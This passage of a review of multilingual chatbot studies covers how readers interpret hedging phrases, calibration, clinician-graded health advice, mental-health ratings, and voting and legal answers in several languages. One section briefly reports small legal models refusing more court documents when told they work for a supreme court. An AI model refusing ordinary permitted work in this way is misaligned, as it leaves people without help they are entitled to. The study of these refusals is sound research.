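This places as much of the curve as possible inside the readers' intervals. A single curve works poorly when readers split into two groups, which happened for 25% of the Japanese phrases, 14% of the English ones and 1% of the Mandarin ones. One of the Japanese phrases meant roughly "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now". Some readers thought it expressed almost no confidence, and others thought it expressed low to moderate confidence.

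Japanese readers gave high-certainty phrases lower probabilities than readers of any other language, while Italian and Hindi readers gave the least certain phrases higher probabilities. Because the phrases were not translations of one another, the low Japanese figures could come from more cautious readers or from GPT-5 mini writing weaker phrases in Japanese.

The researchers' screening of readers may also hide some of the variation they were looking for. They began with ten readers per language and removed anyone who gave a high-certainty phrase a minimum below 40% or a low-certainty phrase a maximum above 60%. This removed three Hindi readers, two Mandarin readers and one Japanese reader, but nobody in the four European languages. Some of the six were probably not paying attention, but a reader who regards hedging as mere politeness might well give a hedged answer 70%, and the rule would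 remove that reader too.

Rathi and colleagues similarly kept only the raters whose ratings best matched the researchers' own. A check unrelated to hedging, such as "Move the slider to 20", would catch careless raters without this side effect.

### Calibration by language and method

Once a phrase has a probability, researchers can compare it with how often the answers that contain it are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N answers into bins by their confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of answers n_b in the bin:

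ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers sound 90% certain and are right 70% of the time, while the other half sound 60% certain and are right 65% of the time. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. Only the first half would lead readers to trust the model too much, but ECE counts underconfidence as heavily as overconfidence. For phrases with a Beta distribution, Terranova and colleagues divide each answer among the bins, so if 30% of the area under a phrase's curve lies between 0.7 and 0.8, 30% of the answer counts in that bin.

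They tested 23 small and medium-sized open models on multiple-choice questions, using four sources of confidence.

| Source of confidence | What it measures | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Internal probability | The probability the model assigns to the option it chooses | Best |
| Repeated answers | How many of ten runs give the most common answer | Second |
| Hedges and strengtheners | The probability that readers attach to the phrase | Third |
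| Stated percentage | A number the model writes, such as 73% | Worst |

The two sources that an ordinary user can see in a single answer performed worst. On questions without answer options, which are closer to normal use, hedges did better than internal probabilities but still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.49.

Across the four methods, models were best calibrated in English and reliably worse in every other language except French. They were better calibrated in Mandarin than in Japanese or Italian, and better in German than in Italian. Lower accuracy outside English explains part of this, but language still made a difference after Terranova and colleagues allowed for accuracy. This difference was clearest when models expressed their confidence in words. Human readers supplied the probabilities for those words, so this difference may reflect how people interpret the phrases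 as well as how models use them.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) surveyed people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Interpretations in different languages became more alike when the IPCC's words came with numerical ranges. A chatbot could add numbers too, but because stated percentages perform poorly, readers everywhere would then agree on a figure that may be wrong.

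More capable models do not use hedges consistently either. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study estimated a model's real confidence in a statement by asking the question again several times and checking how often the new answers contradicted it. It used the average confidence behind each hedge to predict the model's confidence when it used that hedge again. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 for the same kind of question and 0.26 for other kinds. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12. So even within one language, "probably" may mean something different in a chatbot's answer about history than in its answer about medicine.

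### Why readers can hear doubt and still rely on an answer

The two multilingual studies seem to disagree about Japanese readers. Rathi and colleagues found that bilinguals relied more on answers with certainty phrases in Japanese than in English. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese readers saw less certainty in strong phrases than English readers did, but they found no reliable difference between the two groups for hedges.

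Both results can be true, because perceived confidence and reliance are different things. One study asked how sure the AI seemed to be, and the other asked what the reader would do. A sensible reader decides by weighing the risk of a wrong answer against the trouble of checking. Let q be the reader's own estimate that the answer is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of looking it up. Relying makes sense when (1 − q) × L is less than c, or in other words when

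q > 1 − c/L

Two readers can agree on how certain an answer sounds and still differ on whether to rely on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relying on a wrong answer wastes ten minutes and looking up the right one takes three. Relying on the chatbot then saves time on average only if its answer is more than 70% likely to be right. Both readers think the answer sounds 60% certain. The first takes the wording literally and looks the answer up. The second assumes that the wording is just polite and that the AI is usually right, puts the real chance at 80%, and uses the answer.

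Rathi and colleagues found a similar split. *To omou* sounded so uncertain to the Japanese raters that they classed it as a hedge, yet the bilingual readers relied on Japanese hedges more than on English ones.

The studies also differed in ways that could explain their disagreement without any such reasoning. One had 45 Japanese–English bilinguals, the other had nine native Japanese speakers, and the phrases came from different models. The first study compared the same bilinguals' reactions in two languages, while the second compared Japanese readers with other people reading other phrases. Asking one group of Japanese readers both to rate each phrase and to choose whether to rely on it would show how much of the disagreement comes from the question asked.

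## Health advice judged by clinicians and by automated comparison

Several research teams have had clinicians grade chatbots' health advice in two or more languages, because doctors can spot a missing danger sign that patients would seldom notice. Other teams have used language models to compare the content of the answers. The teams disagree about which language gets the better advice, and the choice of doctors may explain part of the difference.

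### Six languages and twelve doctors

*Asymmetry between warmth and clinical substance in multilingual consumer health AI*, a preprint from May 2026, compares ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 21 questions taken from patients' posts in online forums. The four chatbots answered each question in English, Hebrew, French, Russian, Arabic and Thai, for a total of 504 answers. Two physicians per language scored every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, safety, referral, cultural and local fit, and empathy, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

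The preprint measures the effect of language with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups:

η² = Σ n_g (x̄_g − x̄)² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

Here x_i is a single score, x̄ the overall average, x̄_g the average for one language and n_g the number of scores in that language. Suppose two English answers score 4 and 5, and two Thai answers score 2 and 3. The overall average is 3.5, and the squared distances of the four scores from it add up to 5. The gap between the two language averages accounts for 4 of that, so η² is 4/5, or 0.8.

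Language accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the doctors' composite score for clinical substance, while the choice of chatbot accounted for only 3.5%. Language accounted for 2.9% of the variation in empathy, so patients writing in different languages got answers of similar warmth.

The preprint describes the effect on substance as 9.5 times the effect on empathy. That is correct for η², but η² uses squared distances, which exaggerate the contrast. The language averages typically lay 0.52 standard deviations from the overall average for substance and 0.17 for empathy, a ratio of about three. Unlike empathy, substance is also a composite score, and averaging several scores cancels some of the random variation in each. This raises η² even if the gaps between languages stay the same. On their own, accuracy, safety and referral each had an η² of about 0.11, so their typical gaps were about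 twice the gap for empathy. Cultural and local fit had the largest η², 0.272.

A bigger problem is that each language had its own pair of doctors, so strict marking cannot be distinguished from poor answers. The strictness need not be extreme to matter. If accuracy scores within each language had a standard deviation of 0.8 points and three of the six pairs marked 0.56 points lower than the other three, η² would be 0.11 even with equally good answers in every language.

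The empathy scores are some evidence that the doctors were not simply harsh about everything, because harsh doctors would have marked down empathy too. But two pairs of doctors who agree on what counts as kind could still disagree about how much of a guideline an answer has to cover. The preprint could have separated differences in the answers from differences in the doctors' standards if all twelve doctors had scored the same set of answers, translated for each pair.

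The same doubt affects the paper's most alarming figures. The share of ratings classed as catastrophic was 3.6% in English and 15.5% in both Hebrew and Thai. With 84 answers and two doctors per language, these percentages correspond to 6 and 26 of 168 ratings. Both doctors could have flagged the same 13 answers to produce the 26, which would be strong evidence of danger, or one severe doctor could have flagged 23 answers while the other flagged three.

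Warmth gave patients no help in spotting the dangerous answers. To test this, the preprint uses the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen catastrophic answer has a lower empathy score than a randomly chosen other answer, counting ties as half:

AUC = P(E_catastrophic < E_other) + ½ P(E_catastrophic = E_other)

The AUC was 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 would mean that the doctors rated every catastrophic answer less empathetic than every other answer. If they gave nearly every answer a 4 or a 5 for empathy, ties alone would keep the AUC close to 0.5, but even then, trusting the kinder answers would not make a patient safer.

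### What the answers left out

The preprint also checked whether answers contained particular facts that a patient would need. Three of these were that stroke treatment is urgent, that the symptoms might point to carbon monoxide, and that a severe allergic reaction at work might be connected with the job. For each fact, the preprint checked 24 answers, from four chatbots in six languages, and none contained it. These omissions are serious, but the English answers had them too, so they are not evidence that people who write in Thai or Hebrew get worse advice than people who write in English.

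None of the 120 answers checked for such facts stated the fact wrongly, so every failure was an omission. English answers can also fail patients more obviously. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, with 60 realistic scenarios and 960 interactions. The tool advised too little urgency in more than half of the cases physicians considered emergencies. It often reassured the patient even though its own explanation mentioned the dangerous finding.

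ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reactions, although the preprint found omissions on both subjects. These results are compatible because a chatbot can tell someone with a drooping face to call an ambulance without explaining that treatment depends on how long ago the symptoms began. A reader who doesn't know that may decide to wait.

When an emergency number was relevant, 34.5% of the non-English answers gave the correct local one. None gave 911, the American number, so the chatbots were not simply translating advice written for Americans. A chatbot can guess the user's country from Hebrew or Thai. Arabic is spoken in many countries, so a chatbot answering in Arabic could ask where the user is or list the likely numbers.

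The preprint also suggests that the properties of a language predict how badly chatbots will serve its speakers. Its statistical model uses three properties: the language's distance from English in a database of linguistic features, how many tokens software splits its words into, and its place on a scale of how much data is available. The model reached an AUC of 0.90, and 0.92 on cases left out of the fitting.

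Those figures are weak evidence because each property has only six values, one per language. A model that combines three properties can fit almost any ranking of six languages, including one that reflects how strict the doctors were. Predictions also tend to get slightly worse on unseen cases, so the small rise to 0.92 is no sign of strength. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to predict the results for a dozen new languages before collecting answers in them.

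### The same clinicians in two languages

An, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, avoided the problem of separate raters by having the same five clinicians judge the answers in both English and Traditional Chinese. The clinicians were two family doctors, two oncologists and a nurse, all from Hong Kong. Four chatbots answered 25 questions once in each language. The questions came from local cancer charities and online patient groups, and covered subjects such as recurrence, late effects of treatment and emotional support. Each clinician scored the answers' usefulness from 1 to 5, and the group decided together whether an answer was unsafe.

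| Chatbot | Usefulness, English | Usefulness, Chinese | Unsafe of 25, English | Unsafe of 25, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.99 | 4.21 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.91 | 4.07 | 0 | 5 |
| HK Chat | 3.70 | 4.03 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 3.61 | 3.84 | 4 | 2 |

All four chatbots scored higher in Chinese, by 0.16 to 0.33 points. The totals for unsafe answers, 12 in English and 8 in Chinese, are too close to show a difference. Even DeepSeek's change from none to five could be chance. If the risk were the same in both languages, five questions that each produced an unsafe answer in only one language would all do so in the same language one time in 16. With four chatbots tested, one such result is not very surprising.

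The unsafe answers did go wrong in different ways in the two languages. Four of the 12 in English relied on services or rules that did not fit Hong Kong, such as support organisations in another country, while none of the Chinese ones did. The chatbots may have had better clues to the patient's location in Chinese in this case, because traditional characters suggest Hong Kong or Taiwan, while English could come from almost anywhere. Other English answers interpreted symptoms or test results too confidently, such as by reassuring a patient about changing levels of a prostate cancer marker. In Chinese, half of the unsafe answers went too far in managing patients' illnesses, and two recommended additional therapies of uncertain safety. A developer who wanted to make these chatbots more cautious would have to correct different kinds of error in each language.

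The same clinicians rated both languages, so differences between raters can't explain a gap, but other factors could. The clinicians could see which language they were reading. The questions were originally posts from Hong Kong patients, and the English versions were translations, which may have read less naturally. Each question was also answered only once, so there is no way to tell how much the answers vary from run to run.

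The clinicians also agreed little about usefulness, with an intraclass correlation of 0.27 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none). Their safety judgments were far more reliable, and an independent assessor reached the same verdict on 248 of 250 answers. Since five clinicians in one city disagreed this much about usefulness, ratings from two doctors per language are weak evidence for ranking six languages.

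Raters can also give a chatbot high scores despite noticing faults in it. *Care Is Not a Style Transfer Task* describes a Spanish-language chatbot for people with tuberculosis that experts rated highly on conventional scales. In their written comments, the same experts complained that it gave advice before exploring the problem, read too much distress into messages, used language that patients would find hard to understand and suggested impractical steps. A researcher who compared only its average scores with those of an English version could have missed these problems.

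Averages can also hide harm. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* (2026) compares 276 answers in English and Arabic with international guidelines for people with diabetes who fast. In English, 76.8% of answers fully agreed with the guidelines, compared with 77.5% in Arabic. Most of the other English answers were partly right, but most of the other Arabic answers were harmful or contradicted the guidelines (19 of 138, compared with 11 of 138 in English). Chance could account for this difference (p = 0.064 for the effect of language on safety), but it deserves a larger test because a wrong dose during a fast can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The Arabic answers might also have been expected to be better, given how much has been written about Ramadan in that language.

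### Comparing the content automatically

Clinicians rarely have time to review more than a few hundred answers, so some researchers use language models to compare them. Schlicht and colleagues did this for health questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. They divided each answer into parts and compared the matching parts in two languages, which can expose a missing warning. According to *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), they found that the answers' length and the consistency of their information varied considerably between languages. This method can show that two answers differ, but a clinician still has to decide which one a patient should follow, and sometimes both are right because national guidelines differ.

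In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead gave the judging model a checklist for each question. They began with 60 low-risk health questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine and how it protects people. They wrote each one in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial styles, and in wording that suggested good or poor knowledge of medicine. After also varying the openings, they had 4,320 prompts, which they gave to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3.

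The main score ran from 1 to 5, with higher scores for answers that left out more of what the reader needed, such as thresholds, timelines, risks and next steps. The models gave slightly fuller answers to Chinese prompts than to English ones. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for the other features of the prompts, the difference was 0.145 points, equivalent to about one answer in seven moving by a single point. When they compared only formal prompts that suggested good medical knowledge, four of the five models gave fuller answers in Chinese, and Llama gave fuller ones in English.

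The gap between English and Chinese depended partly on how the question began. Without any special framing, the average score was 2.40 in English and 2.33 in Chinese. When the prompt cited an authority, with an opening such as "According to ADA guidelines", the English average rose to 2.52 and the Chinese average fell slightly, to 2.30. Mentioning the American Diabetes Association thus made English answers a little less detailed, perhaps because the models responded as if the user already knew the guideline. The gap was about three times as large with this opening as without it, so a study that used only one kind of opening would have found a much larger or smaller gap depending on its choice.

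Signs that the user knew little about medicine had a more consistent effect than language. They made answers less complete in all five models, by 0.117 points overall, and the effect was about the same in English and Chinese. This is unfair even within one language, because people who know little about medicine are the least able to notice what is missing. Colloquial wording alone made almost no difference to the main score.

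Caution hardly varied between the two languages. The models answered every question, almost never deflected one and added almost no disclaimers in either language. Two medically trained researchers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. For routine questions, current chatbots seem to differ between languages in completeness but not in caution. This result can't be extended to emergencies, which Xu and colleagues deliberately left out.

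GPT-5.4 mini scored the answers. On the same sample of 230, its main score matched the human annotators' 82% of the time and never differed by more than one point. But those figures pool the two languages, and a gap of 0.145 points could arise if the model scored Chinese answers slightly more leniently. Such a bias is less likely to explain the effect of medical knowledge, which appears within the English answers alone. Xu and colleagues also collected 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The ten combinations of model and language ranked in a broadly similar order on these posts (correlation 0.71), so the main score seems to reflect something that real users would encounter.

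### When a chatbot judges how ill someone is

A chatbot's advice also depends on how serious it judges a problem to be. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Qwen3 to read social media posts and rate the writer's depression as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. Xu and Hu had the original English posts translated into Chinese, which gave 829 matched pairs.

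Overall accuracy was low and nearly the same in both languages. GPT-4o was right 44.6% of the time in English and 43.3% in Chinese, and Qwen3 44.7% and 41.7%. But both models underestimated severity more often in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated it in 43 posts only in Chinese and in 11 only in English, and Qwen3 in 46 and 17. The difference for each model was about four posts per hundred. GPT-4o also overestimated severity more often in English, in 38 posts against 19. The shift towards milder ratings in Chinese was largest for people with moderate or severe depression, whom a reassuring answer could harm most.

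The main alternative explanation is that translation made the Chinese posts milder. A translator can easily soften despair a little, and the correct ratings were made for the English posts. Xu and Hu checked the translations for meaning and emotional tone. A stronger check would be to have Chinese-speaking clinicians rate the translated posts without seeing the originals. If the clinicians also judged the posts milder, the models would be reading the Chinese correctly.

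In a second test, the models read a short exchange between a chatbot and a person talking about someone with depression, and decided whether it contained stigma. GPT-4o detected 46.6% of the stigmatising exchanges in English and 42.8% in Chinese. The gap was larger for Qwen3, which detected 54.7% in English and 44.1% in Chinese. False alarms were rare in both languages. A website that used either model to remove such comments would miss more of them for Chinese-speaking users, though it would also miss about half in English.

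Xu and Hu connect these results to questionnaires on which both models gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese, though the size of the difference varied a good deal. On a scale for health workers' attitudes, GPT-4o averaged 2.20 out of 5 in Chinese and 1.75 in English. On a scale for personal attitudes to mental illness, its averages were almost the same, at 4.44 out of 7 in Chinese and 4.39 in English. Qwen3 showed no reliable difference on one measure. Both models changed in the same direction on the two kinds of test, but that doesn't establish that a more stigmatising attitude makes them overlook severe depression.

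The depression ratings are consistent with the earlier experiment in which ChatGPT-4o's stated likelihood of recommending a therapist was lower in Chinese. However, neither experiment included a leading model from late 2026.

### Whether it is still better to ask in English

In 2024, Jin, Chandra and colleagues published *Better to Ask in English*, an early comparison of health answers in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Scientific American reported that 10% of GPT-3.5's English answers were unacceptable, compared with 20% in Spanish, 23% in Chinese and about 45% in Hindi. GPT-3.5 graded its own answers, and people checked a sample. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but a gap of that size was still alarming. In an announcement titled *Chatbots Are Poor Multilingual Healthcare Consultants, Study Finds*, the researchers' university, Georgia Tech, warned people who don't speak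 English against relying on chatbots such as ChatGPT for health advice.

Later models narrowed the gap, at least in some languages. *Assessing the Accuracy of ChatGPT in Answering Questions About Prolonged Disorders* (2025) tested GPT-4o and its successor in reasoning tasks, o1, on questions about patients who remain unconscious or barely conscious for a long time. On questions about clinical facts, GPT-4o did reliably better in English than in Italian, but o1 did not. The share of correct answers, complete or not, ranged from 80.7% for GPT-4o in Italian to 96.8% for o1 in English.

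Raters also found o1 less empathetic than GPT-4o in both languages. It recommended seeing a health professional more often, but the increase was statistically reliable only in Italian. So an update can make a chatbot more accurate in every language but change its manner more in one than in another.

Chatbots still did better in English in several comparisons published in 2026. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* tested how chatbots adjust doses for older patients with weak kidneys. Nearly all the chatbots scored higher in English than in German, even though German is a high-resource language. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* reports that answers about dental emergencies were slightly more accurate in English than in Arabic and Chinese.

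Coşkun, Karaman and colleagues (2026), in *Information Quality and Semantic Stability of AI Chatbot Responses*, found that experts rated answers about dentures higher in English than in Turkish. They repeated their questions in several sessions, which few of these studies did, and tried different Turkish wordings with the same meaning. The answers varied between sessions and between wordings. A single Turkish translation may therefore make the Turkish answers look better or worse than another equally good translation would.

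The leading models of late 2026 seem to make fewer dangerous errors in either language. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (2026) tested models including ChatGPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about a disease that destroys the hip joint. Raters found some minor safety omissions but no serious ones in English or Chinese. Each model gave 36 answers per language, so a model that makes serious omissions in up to about 8% of answers would still have a reasonable chance of showing none. The disease also progresses over months, so the models had few chances to miss an emergency.

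The strongest evidence of equal performance across languages comes from diagnosis. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* covers 4,917 cases of 360 genetic diseases in ten languages, far more cases than any of the studies of advice. Its prompts use standard medical terms, with official translations and a fixed template for each language, whereas a parent would describe proximal muscle weakness by writing that a child keeps falling over. A model may diagnose the diseases equally well in all ten languages and still omit different things from its advice to that parent, depending on the language.

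Switching to English also has drawbacks. People often write more simply in a second language and may not know the medical terms, and in the *MIRA* audit, wording that suggested poor medical knowledge led to less detailed answers. None of these studies tested second-language writers, so it is unclear whether a Hindi speaker would get a better answer by switching to English. An English answer would also be harder for them to read, which matters if it says when to call an ambulance.

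For many patients, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a web search in their own language. *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026) compares the two in English and Romanian. Romanian websites were less complete than English ones and lacked several topics parents might need. Chatbots were about as good as the websites overall, and more accurate when the researchers asked about each topic separately, particularly in Romanian. A Romanian-speaking parent may therefore get a less complete answer from a chatbot than an English-speaking parent would, but still learn more than from a web search, provided they know which questions to ask.

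## Voting, legal and public-service questions

State law settles most of what a voter needs to know, so researchers can check answers about voting against official deadlines and lists of accepted documents. Doctors, by contrast, may disagree about what a health answer should contain. Questions about immigration, benefits or rent are also harder to test than questions about voting, partly because a chatbot must first work out which country's rules apply.

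### Voting questions in ten US states

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) compared six chatbots' answers to election questions in English and Spanish. The researchers work at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five that contained false or misleading claims. They collected 2,400 answers in June 2026, with web search switched on.

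For each ordinary question, the researchers compiled a full answer from official sources, with the deadlines, exceptions and steps a voter would need. A language model then flagged possible faults in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts graded the answers as accurate and complete, incomplete or unclear, outdated, or wrong. An incomplete answer was basically correct but could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. The analysts seem to have used this grade for some milder omissions too.

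The table gives the share of accurate and complete answers. The Spanish figures for Grok and Claude come from subtracting the reported drops.

| Model | English | Spanish | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | Below 64% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% | 23 |
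| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 |
| All six | 71% | 55% | 16 |

Gemini was nearly as good as GPT-5.5 in English but at least 18 points worse in Spanish, a gap that someone choosing a chatbot by its English results would have missed. GPT-5.5's share of faulty answers rose by only 7 points, from 11% in English to 18% in Spanish, but that is about the same proportional increase as Muse Spark's.

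Outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish, which accounts for six of the 16 points. The other ten or so come from answers that were right at the core but incomplete. (One passage of the audit gives the overall gap as 14 points, but the percentages elsewhere imply 16.)

There were 900 ordinary answers in each language. If they were all independent, the 95% margin of error for the gap would be

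1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29/900 + 0.55 × 0.45/900) ≈ 0.044

or 16 ± 4.4 points. This is only a rough guide, because the answers are not independent. Seven of the 15 questions are much the same in every state, and the six models often share an error. If all six always succeeded or failed together, the 900 answers would amount to only 150 independent results, and the margin would be about 11 points. On the other hand, asking the same questions in both languages removes some of the variation that the formula includes. The overall gap is very unlikely to be chance, but the same formula gives margins of about 8 points for GPT-5.5 and 11 for Grok, so their individual drops could be.

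A margin of error doesn't account for stricter grading in one language. To check for this, analysts compared 300 answers side by side, drawn from the questions on which the English and Spanish grades differed most. This review could find gaps created by uneven grading, but not gaps hidden by it, because it left out questions with smaller differences in grades. The audit also doesn't report how often the analysts agreed with one another.

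### What a Spanish-speaking voter would miss

The question about voting by mail had one of the clearest gaps. The chatbots answered it fully 77% of the time in English and 42% of the time in Spanish. In Spanish, Muse Spark gave a full answer for only one of the ten states.

De la Fuente and colleagues describe the omissions but do not print an English answer beside its Spanish counterpart. Some Spanish answers left out deadlines, some listed only part of the accepted identification, and some did not mention provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible. A voter who forgot her ID and had read only that she needed one might go home without voting. Literal translation also caused confusion, for instance between polling places and county election offices. Despite these gaps, the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones.

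A chatbot may omit a fact that it gives readily when asked, so people who don't know to ask may not learn it. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write a four-digit identification number on their ballot, but a ballot without it can still count if the signature matches. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those nine explained the signature check.

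Some faults had little to do with language. In Arizona, a voter whose signature doesn't match has five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days in at least one language. A voter who believed it would think the deadline was Tuesday 10 November, two days after the real one.

Even in English, more accurate answers can still be incomplete. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers on voting questions. The share of answers with factual errors fell from 7–8% in autumn 2025 to zero in early 2026, but 89% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor in the later round still left someone out.

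### False claims about elections

The language gap almost disappeared when a question contained a false or misleading claim. The six chatbots rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They endorsed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones, too few to show a difference between the languages. Muse Spark rejected the claim more often in Spanish (82%) than in English (76%).

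De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the chatbots did well on old fraud claims because journalists have already debunked those claims at length. Rejecting a claim is also simpler than explaining how to vote by mail, because it takes one clear statement rather than a list of conditions, any of which a chatbot may leave out.

The rejections were less well sourced in Spanish. About 81% of English answers directed the reader to an official source, compared with 69% of Spanish ones. Only 3% of English answers had no linked source, compared with one in six Spanish answers. A language model graded this part of the audit. Analysts checked only 5% of its grades, or about 30 answers, and judged the model to be at least 92% accurate.

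The audit has other limits. The researchers ran each prompt only once. They reached five of the six models through a programming interface instead of the public apps, and typed the questions for Meta's chatbot by hand. They chose the states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, which probably made the answers worse than they would be nationwide. The size of the language gap did not depend on how well the chatbots did in a state overall. It was widest in Minnesota, where 77% of English answers and 50% of Spanish ones were complete.

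### Which country's rules an answer assumes

In an older test for Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, Dugdale, Palta and Olavarría (2024) asked five models, in English and Spanish, 25 questions that an Arizona voter might have. Fact-checkers found wrong information in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones, but with 125 answers per language, chance could explain the difference. The figures are not comparable with ISD's, because the models and questions were different and the fact-checkers counted a broken link as an inaccuracy.

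One question was what it means to be a "federal only voter". In Arizona, this is someone who has not proved their citizenship and so can vote only in federal elections. Asked in Spanish, Meta's Llama 3 described voting in Mexico. Claude 3 Opus told the user to contact the election authorities in their country, and gave Mexico and Venezuela as examples. In English, both models answered as if the user were in the United States, but still got the definition wrong.

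Claude's Spanish reply was not unreasonable, since the question named no country. A question in Spanish about eviction may come from Spain, Mexico or Texas. If a prompt leaves out the place, researchers can't tell whether a bad answer comes from poor knowledge of the law or from a wrong guess about the country. Prompts used to compare languages should name the country or state whose rules apply. ISD's prompts nearly always did. One Spanish question about Ohio omitted the state although the English version named it, but this affected only six answers and could account for at most 0.7 points of the gap.

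In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, deliberately without naming a country. They ran each prompt in English and Chinese, with three different instructions. An annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's rules each one assumed. The table combines the results for all seven models.

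| Instruction to the model | English answers that assumed US rules | Chinese answers that assumed China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 51% |
| Answer directly and concisely | 25% | 45% |
| Give only one answer | 75% | 53% |

In English, the models usually compared countries or stayed general unless they were instructed to give a single answer. In Chinese, they assumed China's rules about half the time, with or without that instruction. A Chinese speaker who has lost a job in Ohio could therefore get a fluent answer about benefits she can't claim. An English speaker in Toronto runs a similar risk, mainly when a company has told its chatbot to give a single answer.

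The prompts were short phrases such as "Legal protections against discrimination", and real users often give more clues. Still, the pattern held in all seven models, American and Chinese. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask where the user is, or start by saying which country's rules it is describing. They acknowledge that extra questions can burden newcomers who don't yet know a country's official terms.

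### Knowledge of the law in two languages

The language of a question may matter much less once the prompt names the law. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three freely available models about two data protection laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a newer Saudi law. Each of the 120 questions had an English and an Arabic version. Some asked which article of the law covers a subject, and others asked for an article that does not exist.

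On straightforward questions about which article applies, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 7% to 40% for the Saudi law. Overall accuracy was about 62% in both English and Arabic, with one model doing slightly better in Arabic and two slightly better in English. A compliance officer in Riyadh would gain little by switching to English, because the models were unreliable on the Saudi law in both languages. The models' stated confidence would not help the officer spot invented citations either, since it was at least 80% for 91% of them.

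Alrajeh's and ISD's results are compatible. Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers because of limits on free use, so the test could have missed a language gap of up to about ten points. It also measured only whether a model could name the right article. ISD's Spanish answers usually had the main fact right but lacked the details, and a test of article numbers cannot detect that failure.

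Other legal tests also give no simple ranking of languages. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) found that answers in English generally varied less from run to run, but answers in other languages were sometimes more accurate.

Refusals can also vary by language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) tested small models that a court could run on its own computers, using 30 real legal documents in English, French and German. Telling Llama 3.1 that it was working for a supreme court raised its refusals from 3 to 16 in English, but only from 2 to 3 in French and from 3 to 4 in German. Another model, Apertus, went from 0 to 5 refusals in French. The counts are small, but in a court that works in several languages, the software could handle a document in one language and refuse it in another.

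### Advice for migrants and refugees

Many people who need legal advice in another language ask about immigration. It is the most-searched topic on the Spanish site of Illinois Legal Aid Online, which served 65,000 users in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to KRCU's *AI Helps Close the Spanish Legal Information Gap in IL* (2026). The organisation now uses AI to make this information easier to find.

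Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports a test of the questions refugees ask about asylum, health care and schools. Experts wrote 120 prompts, according to the published dataset, Mozilla Data Collective's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)*. Eight linguists then made 655 evaluations of answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small, comparing English with Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. They found the non-English answers less accurate, less specific and harder to act on than the English ones. The gaps were largest in Kurdish and Pashto, and some of the Kurdish text was nonsense.

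In one scenario, an undocumented person who could not see a doctor described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss. The models listed herbal remedies in every run outside English. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list them and urged the person to get medical care, which was more useful.

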